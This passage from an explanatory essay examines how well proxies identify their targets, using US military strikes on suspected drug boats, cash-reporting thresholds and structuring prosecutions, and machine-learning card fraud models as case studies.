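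At a Senate hearing on 2 June 2026, Senator Tim Kaine, who had seen the classified criteria, said that evidence of drugs on the boat was not among them. *Drug cartels adapt as US boat strikes fail to curb cocaine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Rubio conceded this but said intelligence must show "true links" to criminal activity. Senator Rand Paul added that the criteria do not require weapons either. The Washington Post reported in December 2025 that the military did consider the presence of drugs, along with the boat's route and intercepted messages, when judging affiliation. Both accounts could be true if drugs count as evidence but are not required.

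Leaving drugs out of the criteria makes some practical sense, since an aircraft often cannot see what is in a boat. But it means the campaign has two target categories, people moving drugs and people linked to listed groups, and a boat can belong to one without the other. Jeremy McDermott of InSight Crime, which tracks organised crime, says the smuggling networks in Sucre, the Venezuelan state that some of the first boats left from, are local gangs that are not on the list. Rubio's defence, reported in *What to know about US military boat strikes* (Briceño, 2026), was that a legal officer reviews every strike. The officer can check whether a boat meets the criteria, but this does not establish whether the criteria identify traffickers.

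### How traffickers responded

The strikes seem to have worked at first. After two months, analysts at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported that the attacks had disrupted smuggling routes and that cocaine prices and drug-related violence had risen. A later DEA assessment, which The Washington Post obtained in July 2026, found that prices had returned to their earlier levels (the Post's story ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *67 boat strikes. 221 dead. The cocaine hasn’t slowed, officials report*). Traffickers had moved to larger boats, kept closer to the coast, where American forces are less likely to fire, and made more use of aircraft.

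A senior Colombian security official told the Post that more cocaine was also leaving through ports on large ships. Donovan had told Congress in March that traffickers might be using more shipping containers, though he could not give percentages. All of these changes are forms of evasion. They cost money, but traffickers can afford them. An Ecuadorian naval intelligence official told the Post that cartels do not mind paying five or ten times as much for freight.

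The switch was not complete, and the attackers also adjusted. Their first target after the summer pause was a "low-profile vessel" in the eastern Pacific, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, August 23, 2026* (2026). The target announced in September was again a speedboat.

### Fewer speedboats or less cocaine

In March 2026 Joseph Humire, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that drug vessel movements had dropped by 20% in the Caribbean and 25% in the eastern Pacific. By September the Pentagon was claiming reductions in "illicit maritime activity" of 65% in the western Caribbean, 60% in the eastern Caribbean and nearly 50% in key areas of the eastern Pacific, according to *Officials Provide Progress Update on Major Operation 1 Year After its Launch* (Olay, 2026). Southern Command has not published how it measures the operation's effectiveness.

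Suppose traffickers ship 100 tons of cocaine a month, 60 by speedboat and 40 by other means, and the strikes halve the speedboat traffic. If shipments by other means stay at 40 tons, the total falls to 70. If the missing 30 tons moves to containers, the total is still 100. An air patrol would count the same number of speedboats in both cases, so the count can't show whether traffickers are shipping less cocaine or shipping it another way.

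The count could also fall because people who never smuggled anything stopped going out. Whole communities gave up fishing out of fear of the strikes, according to the New York Times, and Trump said he wouldn't want to go fishing there. If analysts judge boats "illicit" partly by their shape and route, a fisherman who stays ashore lowers the count just as a smuggler would.

Rubio made the same kind of inference from the absence of targets. In December 2025 he said there had been no Caribbean strike for almost five weeks because "no one wants to get on a boat anymore". WOLA lists 12 strikes in the Caribbean from January through November 2026.

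Evidence on the total cocaine supply mostly supports the view that traffickers switched vehicles. In May 2026 street prices in many American cities were still $60 to $100 a gram, about the same as before the strikes. Pentagon officials told senators that confiscated cocaine remained very pure, which suggests that dealers did not need to dilute it to make their supplies last. Isacson and Walsh found that border authorities seized 57,688 pounds of cocaine in the ten months after the strikes began, 2% more than the 56,629 pounds seized in the ten months before. Small Wars Journal compared fiscal years and found seizures on course to fall by 5.4%. Both changes are far smaller than the reported fall in boat traffic.

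These measures would miss a modest success, though. World cocaine production quadrupled between 2014 and 2024, so prices might have fallen further without the strikes. Costs at sea also have little effect on street prices. An Ecuadorian police chief said that traffickers had to more than double what they paid small-boat crews. If a crew carrying a ton now gets $40,000 instead of $20,000, a gram costs two cents more. And Lee Schlenker of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, says that most drugs on the boats sunk in the Caribbean were probably going to Europe, in which case losing them would barely affect American prices.

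Coast Guard seizures were 36% lower in the six months to March 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. Trafficking may have declined, but the Coast Guard also had fewer ships looking for it, with about two cutters a day in the area in spring 2026, down from five in August and September 2025. Seizures were also unusually high in the comparison year, fiscal 2025, at more than three times the Coast Guard's annual average, according to The Maritime Executive.

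Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded to the DEA's findings by saying that adaptation does not show the pressure is failing. "It demonstrates that we are imposing systemic friction on their operations," he told the Post. He has a point, since longer routes and better-paid crews cost money. But if the Pentagon counts both fewer speedboats and a move to containers as success, it cannot use either to detect failure. To support Parnell's claim, it would need to show that the extra costs have reduced the amount of cocaine delivered.

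An unnamed military official told the New York Times in May 2026 that extra aircraft had cut a drug boat's chance of evading the military from 50% to 25%. That would be a recall of roughly 75% among drug boats, not among all shipments. From April to June the military struck 19 boats, and the Coast Guard made 25 interdictions and seized nearly 21 tons of cocaine. If those 44 boats were three quarters of the traffic, only about 59 drug boats sailed in those three months. If they all carried as much as the boats the Coast Guard intercepted, their loads would total about 50 tons, while the world produces roughly 1,000 tons in the same time. So either the official was too optimistic, or the figure covers a small area, or most cocaine travels some other way.

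### A strike destroys the evidence

To measure precision, the military would need to know how many of the boats it struck were carrying drugs, but a missile usually sinks the cargo and kills the people who could identify it. Unlike the supermarket guard, who learned whether the people he stopped had stolen anything, the military mostly doesn't find out whether it was right. It still calls all the dead "narco-terrorists" in its announcements.

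After a strike in November 2025, two bodies and a burned boat washed ashore in La Guajira, Colombia, with packets that reportedly held traces of something like marijuana. Rescuers have recovered only three survivors, and military briefers admitted to members of Congress that they lacked the evidence to hold or prosecute survivors. Holding or prosecuting someone takes more evidence than showing that a boat carried drugs, so the admission does not prove the strikes hit the wrong boats.

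Reporters have supplied most of the other labels. A group of Latin American news organisations, working with the monitoring group Airwars (2026), at least partly identified 20 of the more than 190 people killed up to May 2026. The Associated Press learned about nine dead men from one Venezuelan town. They included labourers, a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver, two minor career criminals and a well-known crime boss. Residents said most had been making their first or second trip on such a boat. These cases are not a random sample, because many families were afraid to talk.

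The first boat remains the most doubtful. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) points out that 11 people is a strange crew for a drug run, since almost every later strike killed between one and four. Asked in a classified briefing whether some of the 11 could have been victims of human trafficking, a rear admiral on the Pentagon's Joint Staff replied, "They could be." In an August 2026 letter to Trump, reproduced in his office's *Kaine Presses President on Military Strikes in Caribbean and Pacific*, Senator Tim Kaine wrote that, after reading the military's classified reports, he believed the strikes had killed people who were not involved in trafficking. Kaine is a leading opponent of the campaign, and outsiders cannot check the files he read.

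The strikes may also make later targeting less accurate. A DEA official told the Post that the agency was withdrawing low-level informants so that American attacks would not kill them. Canada and the Netherlands have restricted the intelligence they share, and Britain reportedly stopped sharing information about suspected drug boats. The military is losing some of the information that could distinguish smugglers from fishermen, which it needs if a boat's shape and route were never enough on their own.

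### Coast Guard boardings as a comparison

The Coast Guard can search the boats it stops. *Coast Guard Did NOT Report 21% Of Suspected Trafficking Boats Stopped* (Malashenko, 2025) reproduces a Coast Guard letter to Paul that gives the results for suspected smuggling boats from 1 September 2024 to 7 October 2025. Each row below includes the boats in the rows beneath it.

| Area | Boats stopped | Without contraband | Share with contraband | Without contraband or any apparent federal crime |
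|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 212 | 41 | 81% | 24 |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 | 80% | 11 |
| Off Venezuela | 14 | 3 | 79% | 2 |

This is a real measurement of precision. The rate is fairly high, and it had been rising. *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches* (Putterman, 2025) reports that 59% of interdictions disrupted a drug run in 2021 and 73% in 2024, based on the Coast Guard's annual figures, which may count cases differently. So there is no sign that the link between suspicious boats and drugs was weakening before the strikes. If the strikes were exactly as accurate as the boardings in the letter, about 14 of the 74 boats carried no contraband.

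The true number could be higher or lower. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, told Putterman that people may demand much more certainty before firing on a boat than before boarding one. Some crews may also have thrown their cargo overboard before the Coast Guard reached them, so a few "empty" boats were probably smuggling. On the other hand, the military's criteria do not require evidence of drugs, and the letter covers only the first five weeks of strikes, before traffickers had much time to adapt. Coast Guard records are also incomplete. According to Fox News, an official review found that 58% of the Coast Guard's counter-drug case files from 2021 to 2023 lacked seizure results.

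A search for contraband also cannot show whether the crew belonged to a listed group, which is what the strike criteria are meant to determine. Investigators would have to question the people aboard to find out. The military can do this when it chooses. U.S. Southern Command's *Interdiction of Narco-Terrorist Refueling Vessel, Aug. 28, 2026* (2026) describes how marines and sailors boarded and searched a suspected refuelling vessel in the eastern Pacific on 28 August 2026 and took the people aboard safely to Ecuador. If the military boarded a random share of the boats that met its strike criteria, it could measure the precision of those criteria directly, much as a bank can release a few suspect payments at random to see how they turn out.

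## Small cash deposits as a sign of money laundering

Drug traffickers collect much of their income in cash, which is hard to spend in bulk until it is in a bank. The United States has tried to catch them when they deposit it since Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970. A 1972 Treasury rule under the act requires banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000. Casinos and *money services businesses*, shops that cash cheques, change currency and send money abroad, must now report them too. Each report gives the customer's name, address, Social Security number and occupation. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, keeps the reports in a database that police forces and other agencies can search.

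The rule was meant to catch people banking the proceeds of crime, and it used the size of the transaction as a proxy. Most people who deposit $12,000 in cash have earned it lawfully, but a report does them little harm, so it was acceptable to flag many innocent people. The rule's weakness was that it was easy to evade. Someone with $45,000 from drug sales could make five deposits of $9,000, and the bank would report none of them. Any published threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it, as chipmakers later did with export limits on AI chips.

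### Splitting deposits becomes a crime

At first no law expressly banned such splitting. Prosecutors relied on general laws against hiding facts from the government, and courts disagreed about whether these applied. One appeals court accepted the approach in 1983, in the case of a defendant who had bought about 21 cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000, worth $185,200 in total. Other courts rejected it. In 1986 Congress settled the matter by making it an offence to "structure" a transaction, which means breaking it up to evade the report. A Senate committee gave the example of someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cheques at different banks so that neither bank will report it.

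Splitting cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, known as structuring, itself became a sign of money laundering. Investigators cannot see why a customer splits a deposit, so they look for patterns, such as several deposits just under $10,000 or on consecutive days. From 1987 the Treasury also required banks to add up each customer's cash transactions over a day, and in 1992 Congress authorised it to require separate reports of suspicious activity. Banks and other firms now report more than 900,000 instances of apparent structuring a year, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

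A $9,500 cash deposit is suspicious only because US banks must report cash deposits over $10,000. Making two trips to the bank when one would do takes effort, so a customer who does it every week may well want to avoid a report. However, some people who are not laundering money also want to avoid reports.

### What *Ratzlaf* required prosecutors to prove

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash, and an official told him the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks, where he bought cheques for $9,500 each. He used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. The government never claimed that the cash came from crime.

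A jury convicted Ratzlaf after finding that he knew about the banks' duty to report and had tried to evade it. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was not enough to convict him. The criminal penalties applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", so prosecutors also had to prove that he knew splitting the money was illegal. All but one of the appeals courts that had considered the question had ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove this.

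Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring "is not inevitably nefarious". She described a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. She added that others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, writing that anyone who splits up tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report knows that the law regulates such transactions. He thought the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible and reopen the loophole that Congress had closed in 1986.

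Congress sided with Blackmun and deleted the word "willful" from the structuring law, as Williams explains in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. Prosecutors must now prove that a person split transactions, knew that banks had to report large ones, and intended to prevent the report. They do not have to prove that the person knew structuring was a crime or that the money was connected to another crime.

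Even after *Ratzlaf*, the government could still confiscate structured money without proving willfulness by using *civil forfeiture*, a lawsuit against the money instead of its owner. To seize an account at the outset, investigators only had to show a judge probable cause to suspect structuring.

### Whose money the tax agency seized

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power hundreds of times. Its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), later checked whose money the IRS had taken. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) covers a random sample from 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. The final sample had 301 cases, and auditors could establish the source of the money in 278 of them.

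| What the auditors found | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Money from crime, or used in another crime | 26 | 9% |
| Lawful money, but a tax violation | 21 | 8% |
| Lawful money and no other offence found | 231 | 83% |

Altogether, 252 of the 278 cases, or 91%, involved lawful funds. The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 cases in the last row. The proxy's precision was 17% if the target category is people hiding a crime other than structuring, or 9% if tax crimes are also excluded from that category.

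The true figure may be somewhat higher because the IRS seldom looked for unpaid tax. The auditors found signs of a civil tax examination in only five of the 301 cases. In interviews, 39 owners admitted wanting to keep their transactions from the government, and one said he "wanted to stay off the IRS's radar". Adding all 39 to the confirmed cases would raise precision to 31% at most. The sample also left out seizures based mainly on other offences, such as drug dealing, so it measures how well the deposit pattern worked as the main evidence, not alongside other clues.

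The pattern was a much better sign of structuring than of money laundering. Of 229 owners whose interview records the auditors read, 141, or 62%, both knew that large transactions required some kind of form and admitted staying under $10,000 on purpose. Richard Weber, who headed the IRS's criminal investigators, relied on this distinction when he said, in a response quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, that his agents had never broken the law, which applies whether the money comes from a legal or an illegal source. But according to the agency's own manual, the purpose of its seizures was to disrupt "criminal enterprises", and most of them did not do that.

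Many of the owners were also bad at evasion, making mistakes that a professional launderer would probably have avoided. In 37% of the 235 cases with usable seizure documents, the bank had added up same-day deposits and filed a report anyway, and in 29% some individual transactions were above $10,000.

Investigators had little reason to look for another crime behind the deposits, because their agencies could profit from a seizure whether or not there was one. Some federal prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, which agents followed with a negotiated settlement. Agencies that helped with a seizure could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds, and by September 2015 the government had approved sharing $25.3 million of the $57.5 million it had kept from structuring seizures since fiscal year 2012. Only one of the owners with lawful funds pursued her case to judgment, and she won because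 the government had filed its complaint too late.

### A convenience store and its bank account

In one case, a convenience store owner who spoke limited English said that federal agents and local police arrived with dogs, searched the shop and blocked the way in and out. By his account, they told him they had seized his bank account, gave him a form consenting to give up the money, and loudly told him to sign it. He signed the same day. The agents would have had to read him his rights if he was in custody, but the IRS denies that he was. The government returned all his money after the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for property rights, took up his case.

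Lawful businesses had various reasons to keep each cash transaction below $10,000. Some had insurance that did not cover larger amounts of cash. Others worried about robbery, wanted to avoid bank fees or didn't have time to fill out the form. Some said a friend or someone at the bank had advised them to do it. Jewellers, pawnbrokers and scrap dealers withdrew cash to buy stock. In 54 of the 229 interviews, owners gave explanations that the auditors considered reasonable, and in 43 of those cases there was no evidence that investigators had taken them into account.

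Much of this happened because the reporting rule itself led honest people to make the deposits that investigators found suspicious. For example, a customer can come under suspicion by making smaller deposits after a bank clerk mentions the paperwork. Someone who stays under $10,000 because of an insurance limit has not committed the offence, but someone who does it to save the bank from filing a report may have, even if all the money was earned legally.

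### Limits on seizures

On 17 October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. A critical New York Times article appeared the same month, and the Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with civil structuring seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, but in 2015 they dropped to 22. From June 2016 the IRS sent about 1,861 letters inviting people whose money had been seized to ask for it back, and by the time of the audit it had received 454 petitions.

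The IRS could have reversed its policy at any time, so members of Congress tried to put the limit into law. Sponsors reintroduced one such bill, the RESPECT Act, in April 2017 (Money Laundering News, 2017), and its main provisions became law as part of the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. The owner can also ask for a prompt court hearing. Structuring remains an offence, and a run of $9,500 deposits can still start an investigation.

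### What the reports contribute

Police and prosecutors want to keep the $10,000 report. GAO surveyed the 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database and estimated that 96% had used the reports between January 2021 and January 2024 and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. Investigators mostly search the database for people they already suspect. A report can reveal a bank account they did not know about, and it may name the person who carried the cash, which ordinary bank records often do not. About two thirds of agencies at least occasionally used the reports to find new cases, and the IRS opened about 35 cases a year from them.

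Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed stressed that criminals know about the rule and try to avoid it. Many saw this as an advantage, because criminals who split their deposits risk a suspicious activity report instead. Agencies opened reports of suspected structuring more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. This is a good argument for using evasion as a lead, but its strength is uncertain because few agencies record how many of those reports led to a launderer.

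Sixty-four percent of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports alone. This is stronger evidence against currency transaction reports than the low readership that critics cite. Agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the more than 167 million reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, but that figure omits searches on agencies' own systems, and low use is normal for a reference database.

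Because of inflation, the rule now covers much more ordinary business than it did at the start, a case of background drift. The $10,000 of 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 money. A threshold that rose with prices would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014.

### A $200 threshold at the border

In March 2025 FinCEN lowered the reporting threshold for cash transactions from $10,000 to $200 for money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, in California and Texas. Congress had authorised such local orders in 1988 because launderers were staying below the national threshold. The Treasury originally planned to keep the orders confidential, explaining in 1989 that once criminals learned where an order applied, they "merely will move on to another non-targeted branch". But FinCEN published the 2025 order, and some of the ZIP codes it covered were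 next to ones it did not cover.

*Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes how the reporting order affected one San Diego shop. The shop had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, but the order covered at least 99% of its business, much of it cashing wages for people without bank accounts, so the threshold no longer separated suspicious customers from the rest. The owner estimated that the reports would take at least 14 extra hours of work a day. In the week the order applied to her shop, she lost 50% to 60% of the customers she explained it to. Some feared ending up on a list of criminals, and some planned to go to shops outside the area, one of which was five minutes' drive away, as a launderer could also have done.

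A district court blocked the order in the San Diego area in spring 2025, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in July 2026. The Ninth Circuit held that FinCEN had probably issued a general rule labelled as an order, without the public consultation required for rules, and had failed to consider the cost to businesses. One of the three judges dissented because he thought the shop had not shown irreparable harm. The court did not decide whether the order violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Papers, Please! (2026), a privacy campaign site, notes that the government has also appealed against an injunction in Texas.

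FinCEN had raised the threshold to $1,000 when it replaced the first order in September 2025, and it has since renewed the scheme twice. The current order runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 and covers parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026). The law firm McDermott, in *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO*, argues that the court's reasoning also casts doubt on these later orders.

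Nationally, thresholds may go up. The American Bankers Association wants a minimum of $30,000 for the cash report and says that banks file 20 million reports a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that officials were considering whether to raise thresholds and take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). FinCEN has also dropped a six-year-old plan to lower a separate threshold for international transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

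A $30,000 threshold would let a trafficker deposit $25,000 at a time without a cash report, though the bank would still have to report anything suspicious. It would also exceed what many small shops take in a week, so fewer honest owners would have a reason to keep their deposits just below it.

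## Payment and account details as signs of fraud

A company that finds an online card payment suspicious usually blocks it, whereas a bank that reports a large cash deposit still accepts the money. The company has to decide while the customer waits and cannot see whether the person entering the card number is the cardholder, so it relies on details such as the device's location.

### How a payment gets its score

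Stripe processes online payments for other businesses. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, said the company's fraud model used thousands of features. A model in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) uses only 14. The table gives examples from both.

| Subject | Features |
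|---|---|
| Card | Whether the security code matches; whether the buyer presented the physical card; number of declined payments in the past day |
| Device | Whether its internet address is in the country that issued the card; whether it uses a service that hides its location |
| Account | Age of the account; how much of the credit limit is in use |
| Purchase | Time since the customer's last payment; number of payments in the past hour; spending in the past 24 hours; the seller's past fraud rate |

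Stripe trains its model on past payments, labeled by whether the cardholder disputed them. Cardholders who see a purchase they did not make dispute it with their bank, and the shop has to return the money. The model learns which combinations of features were common among disputed payments and scores each new payment accordingly. In Manapat's example, Stripe blocks every payment that scores above 50. The target category is fraudulent payments, and a score above 50 is the proxy. Disputes are imperfect labels because some people never notice a small charge and others dispute purchases they did make.

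Fraud is so rare that even a good model flags many honest customers. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) describes a widely used public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from two days in September 2013, of which only 492 were fraudulent. If a model caught all 492 but also flagged 1% of the honest payments, it would wrongly flag about 2,840, and only about 15% of the payments it flagged would be fraudulent.

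### Waiting for disputes

A cardholder may take a week or two months to notice a fraudulent purchase. Manapat described how Stripe allowed for this delay with a model due to launch on 31 December 2013. The company would train the model on payments from January to September and test it on payments from October. It would leave out November and December because many disputes over those payments had yet to arrive. The test data would therefore be at least two months old at launch.

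If fraudsters changed their methods on 1 January, Stripe would not have most of the evidence until about March. Until a dispute arrives, a fraudulent payment that got through looks the same in the records as a legitimate one, so the newest fraud is the hardest to detect. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this gap the "blind period" and estimates that a company can take six months or longer to confirm a problem it has noticed.

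Labels for scams can take even longer. People sometimes need years to realise that an investment or a romance was a fraud, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. Many of the scams that banks recorded in 2025 began well before that year.

### What a block hides

Unlike the supermarket guard, a payment company eventually learns about most of the fraud it let through. But it can't learn from disputes whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent, because no money moved and there is nothing to dispute. A bank can sometimes ask its own customer about a blocked payment, but a company that works for the shop, as Stripe does, usually has no such contact with the cardholder.

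This also makes it hard to train a replacement. Manapat said that when Stripe trained a new model a year later, with the same features and method, it did much worse in testing and then in use. The old model had been blocking the fraud it recognised, so the new one had learned mainly from the fraud that was left. In the abstract for an earlier talk of the same name, Manapat warned that a model trained this way will be biased towards this "residual fraud". Manapat said that fraudsters also adapt, as people often guess, but that this could not explain such a large drop.

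Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 monthly payments are fraudulent. Of these, 800 come through a service that hides the buyer's location, as do 200 honest payments. The first model blocks every payment from that service. The training data for its successor then include the other 200 frauds but no payments from the service, so they contain no evidence that the service is a sign of fraud. If the company retires the old model, the 800 frauds get through again. The link between the service and fraud is as strong as ever, so this is not decoupling, though a manager who sees only the results could easily mistake it for that.

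Insurers lack the labels that payment companies have, because they investigate only the claims with the highest fraud scores and learn nothing about the rest. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, suggest that insurers should choose which claims to investigate at random, with higher-scoring claims more likely to be picked. In their simulations, a model trained only on the top-scoring claims could remain wrong no matter how many claims it was trained on, while random selection appeared to lead to the right answer. They conjecture when this holds but do not prove it.

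### Letting some payments through at random

Stripe's solution was to release a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block, then wait to see which ones cardholders disputed. In the simplest version of this random audit, Stripe releases 5% of the payments that score above the cut-off of 50. Each released payment represents 20 such payments, so it gets a weight of 20 in all later calculations.

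Suppose 1,000 payments score above the cut-off in a month. The company releases 50, and 30 of these turn out to be fraudulent. The estimated precision is 30 / 50, or 60%, which suggests that about 400 of the 1,000 flagged payments were honest. With such a small sample, the margin of error is wide:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points either way. If the true precision fell to 50% the next month, another sample of 50 could easily miss the change. To halve the margin, the company would have to release about four times as many payments.

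To estimate recall, the company also needs the fraud below the cut-off, which disputes eventually reveal. Manapat used invented figures for a million payments:

| Score | Payments | With known outcome | Known fraud | Weight | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The model flags an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. Without the weights, it would seem to flag only 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%. Stripe used the same weights to train new models, so the types of fraud it already blocked kept their proper importance.

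Releasing a flat 5% of payments wastes money on ones that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore released more payments with scores just above 50, where the model was least certain, and very few with scores near 100. A payment with a 20% chance of release gets a weight of 5, and one with a 1% chance gets a weight of 100.

The company can use the same records to test a different cut-off without trying it on customers. In a small example from the talk, a released fraud with a score of 65 has a weight of 5, and a released honest payment with a score between 50 and 62 has a weight of 4. Blocking payments that score above 50 gives a precision of 5 / 9, or 56%. Raising the cut-off to 62 lets the honest payment through and still blocks the fraud.

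The method has two practical problems. If the company releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment counts as 10,000. Stripe's running estimates of precision and recall jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. The calculation also assumes that payments are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat recommended releasing or blocking a buyer's whole session together.

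### The cost of finding out

Random release means allowing fraud on purpose. Manapat imagined a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for this. In Britain, the average fraudulent online or phone purchase was £132 in 2025, so the 30 frauds in the example above would cost about £4,000.

Cardholders usually get their money back. UK Finance says that British banks fully refund customers in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases. In the disputes Manapat described, the shop has already sent out the goods and bears the loss. He did not say whether Stripe repaid shops for the fraud it had chosen to let through. Cardholders still have to spot the charge and replace their card, and they never agreed to take part in a test.

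Not testing has costs too. If 40% of flagged payments in the example are genuine, the company is turning away 400 sales a month, and it would not know this without releasing some flagged payments. Testing also lets the 20 honest buyers in the sample get what they ordered.

### Attackers who stop within hours

A good fraud model can look bad because fraudsters stop using the method it detects. Yeh, Lee and Pan describe a case at Persona, the identity-check company where they work, in *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*. A new model for detecting stolen identity documents did very well in testing. Within hours of its launch, fraudsters noticed that the method no longer worked and stopped using it. The model's measured precision and recall fell sharply, so the company withdrew it, and the fraudsters came back.

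To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 honest people apply for accounts each day, and fraudsters submit 1,000 stolen documents.

| Stage | Stolen documents submitted | Caught | Accepted | Honest people rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – | 0% |
| First hours | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| After most fraudsters leave | 20 | 8 | 12 | 100 | 7% | 40% |

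By the last row, the number of stolen documents that get through has fallen from 1,000 a day to 12, even though the model looks useless. Precision falls because the model still rejects the same number of honest people while little fraud is left to catch. Having less fraud would not by itself lower recall. If the 20 remaining attempts were typical of the original 1,000, the model would catch 18 of them and its recall would still be 90%. Recall drops only if the fraudsters who carry on are harder to catch, which is plausible, since those who are harder to catch have the least reason to leave.

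Random release would not solve this problem. It shows what would have happened to the payments people attempted, but it misses the fraud they never tried because they expected the company to block it. Manapat said he aimed to estimate how the world would have looked without any blocking, but his method does so only if fraudsters keep trying as before. To measure deterrence, a company has to compare total successful fraud before and after launch, including fraud by other methods that attackers may have switched to.

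Yeh and colleagues recommend fixing the share of applicants the company is willing to reject wrongly, for example 0.1%. In a population of one million, reviewers work down from the highest score until they have found 1,000 honest people, and set the cut-off there. The company then runs the model on a stored collection of past attacks and launches it if it catches at least 60% of them. This takes far fewer labels than checking everyone, and the measured catch rate does not fall when attackers leave, but it also does not reflect a new trick until staff add that trick to the collection. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers aim for middling scores, which the reviewers never reach.

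Persona sells fraud detection, so it benefits commercially from the idea that a model with poor results may be valuable. The mechanism is sound, but the paper presents the story as an example, without dates or counts, so it does not establish how often this happens.

### Falsified features at a payment company

*Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) provides better evidence of fraudsters changing their features. The study uses records from a large, unnamed online payment company. Some of the researchers work at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. They believe theirs is the first study to test a defence on real falsified transactions.

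The data cover about 110,000 payments a day between businesses, each with 302 features. Users complained about 200 to 300 payments a day, and the researchers used these complaints as labels. They trained their models on payments from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on payments from 28 November 2022 to 28 January 2023.

Attacks on the company intensified sharply after 1 January, and its loss rate doubled that month. Its risk department concluded that fraudsters had found weaknesses in the detection system and changed the features of their payments to get past it. A model that used all 302 features did much worse from then on. Business payments also change around the New Year holidays, which may explain some of the decline.

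Some features are harder to falsify than others. A fraudster can easily change the amount of a payment, but an account takes time to age. The researchers found that fraudsters could buy an account about six months old for around $42, compared with $21 for a new one, so the manipulation cost of six months of history was about $21. According to the company's statistics, more than 60% of fraudsters gave up buying new accounts when prices rose.

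The defence, called GAMER, uses these costs to decide how far to rely on each feature. Suppose a fraudster pays C to falsify a feature and gains an extra U if the system looks at it. If the system uses the feature with probability p, the fraudster's expected gain is p × U − C. The system sets this to zero by choosing

p = C / U,

or p = 1 if the feature costs more to falsify than the fraudster could gain. For example, if an older account costs $21 more and would bring in an extra $30, the system should use account age 70% of the time. For the real data, the company's experts sorted the features into three groups by cost, and the system used them with probabilities of 90%, 85% and 65%.

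GAMER scores each payment with two models, a full model that uses every feature and another that hides some features at random. It normally uses the full model's score. When the two scores differ by an unusual amount, it treats the difference as a sign of falsification and uses the other model's score, unless the full model has already flagged the payment. It therefore loses little accuracy when no features have been falsified.

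The researchers measured success mainly with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

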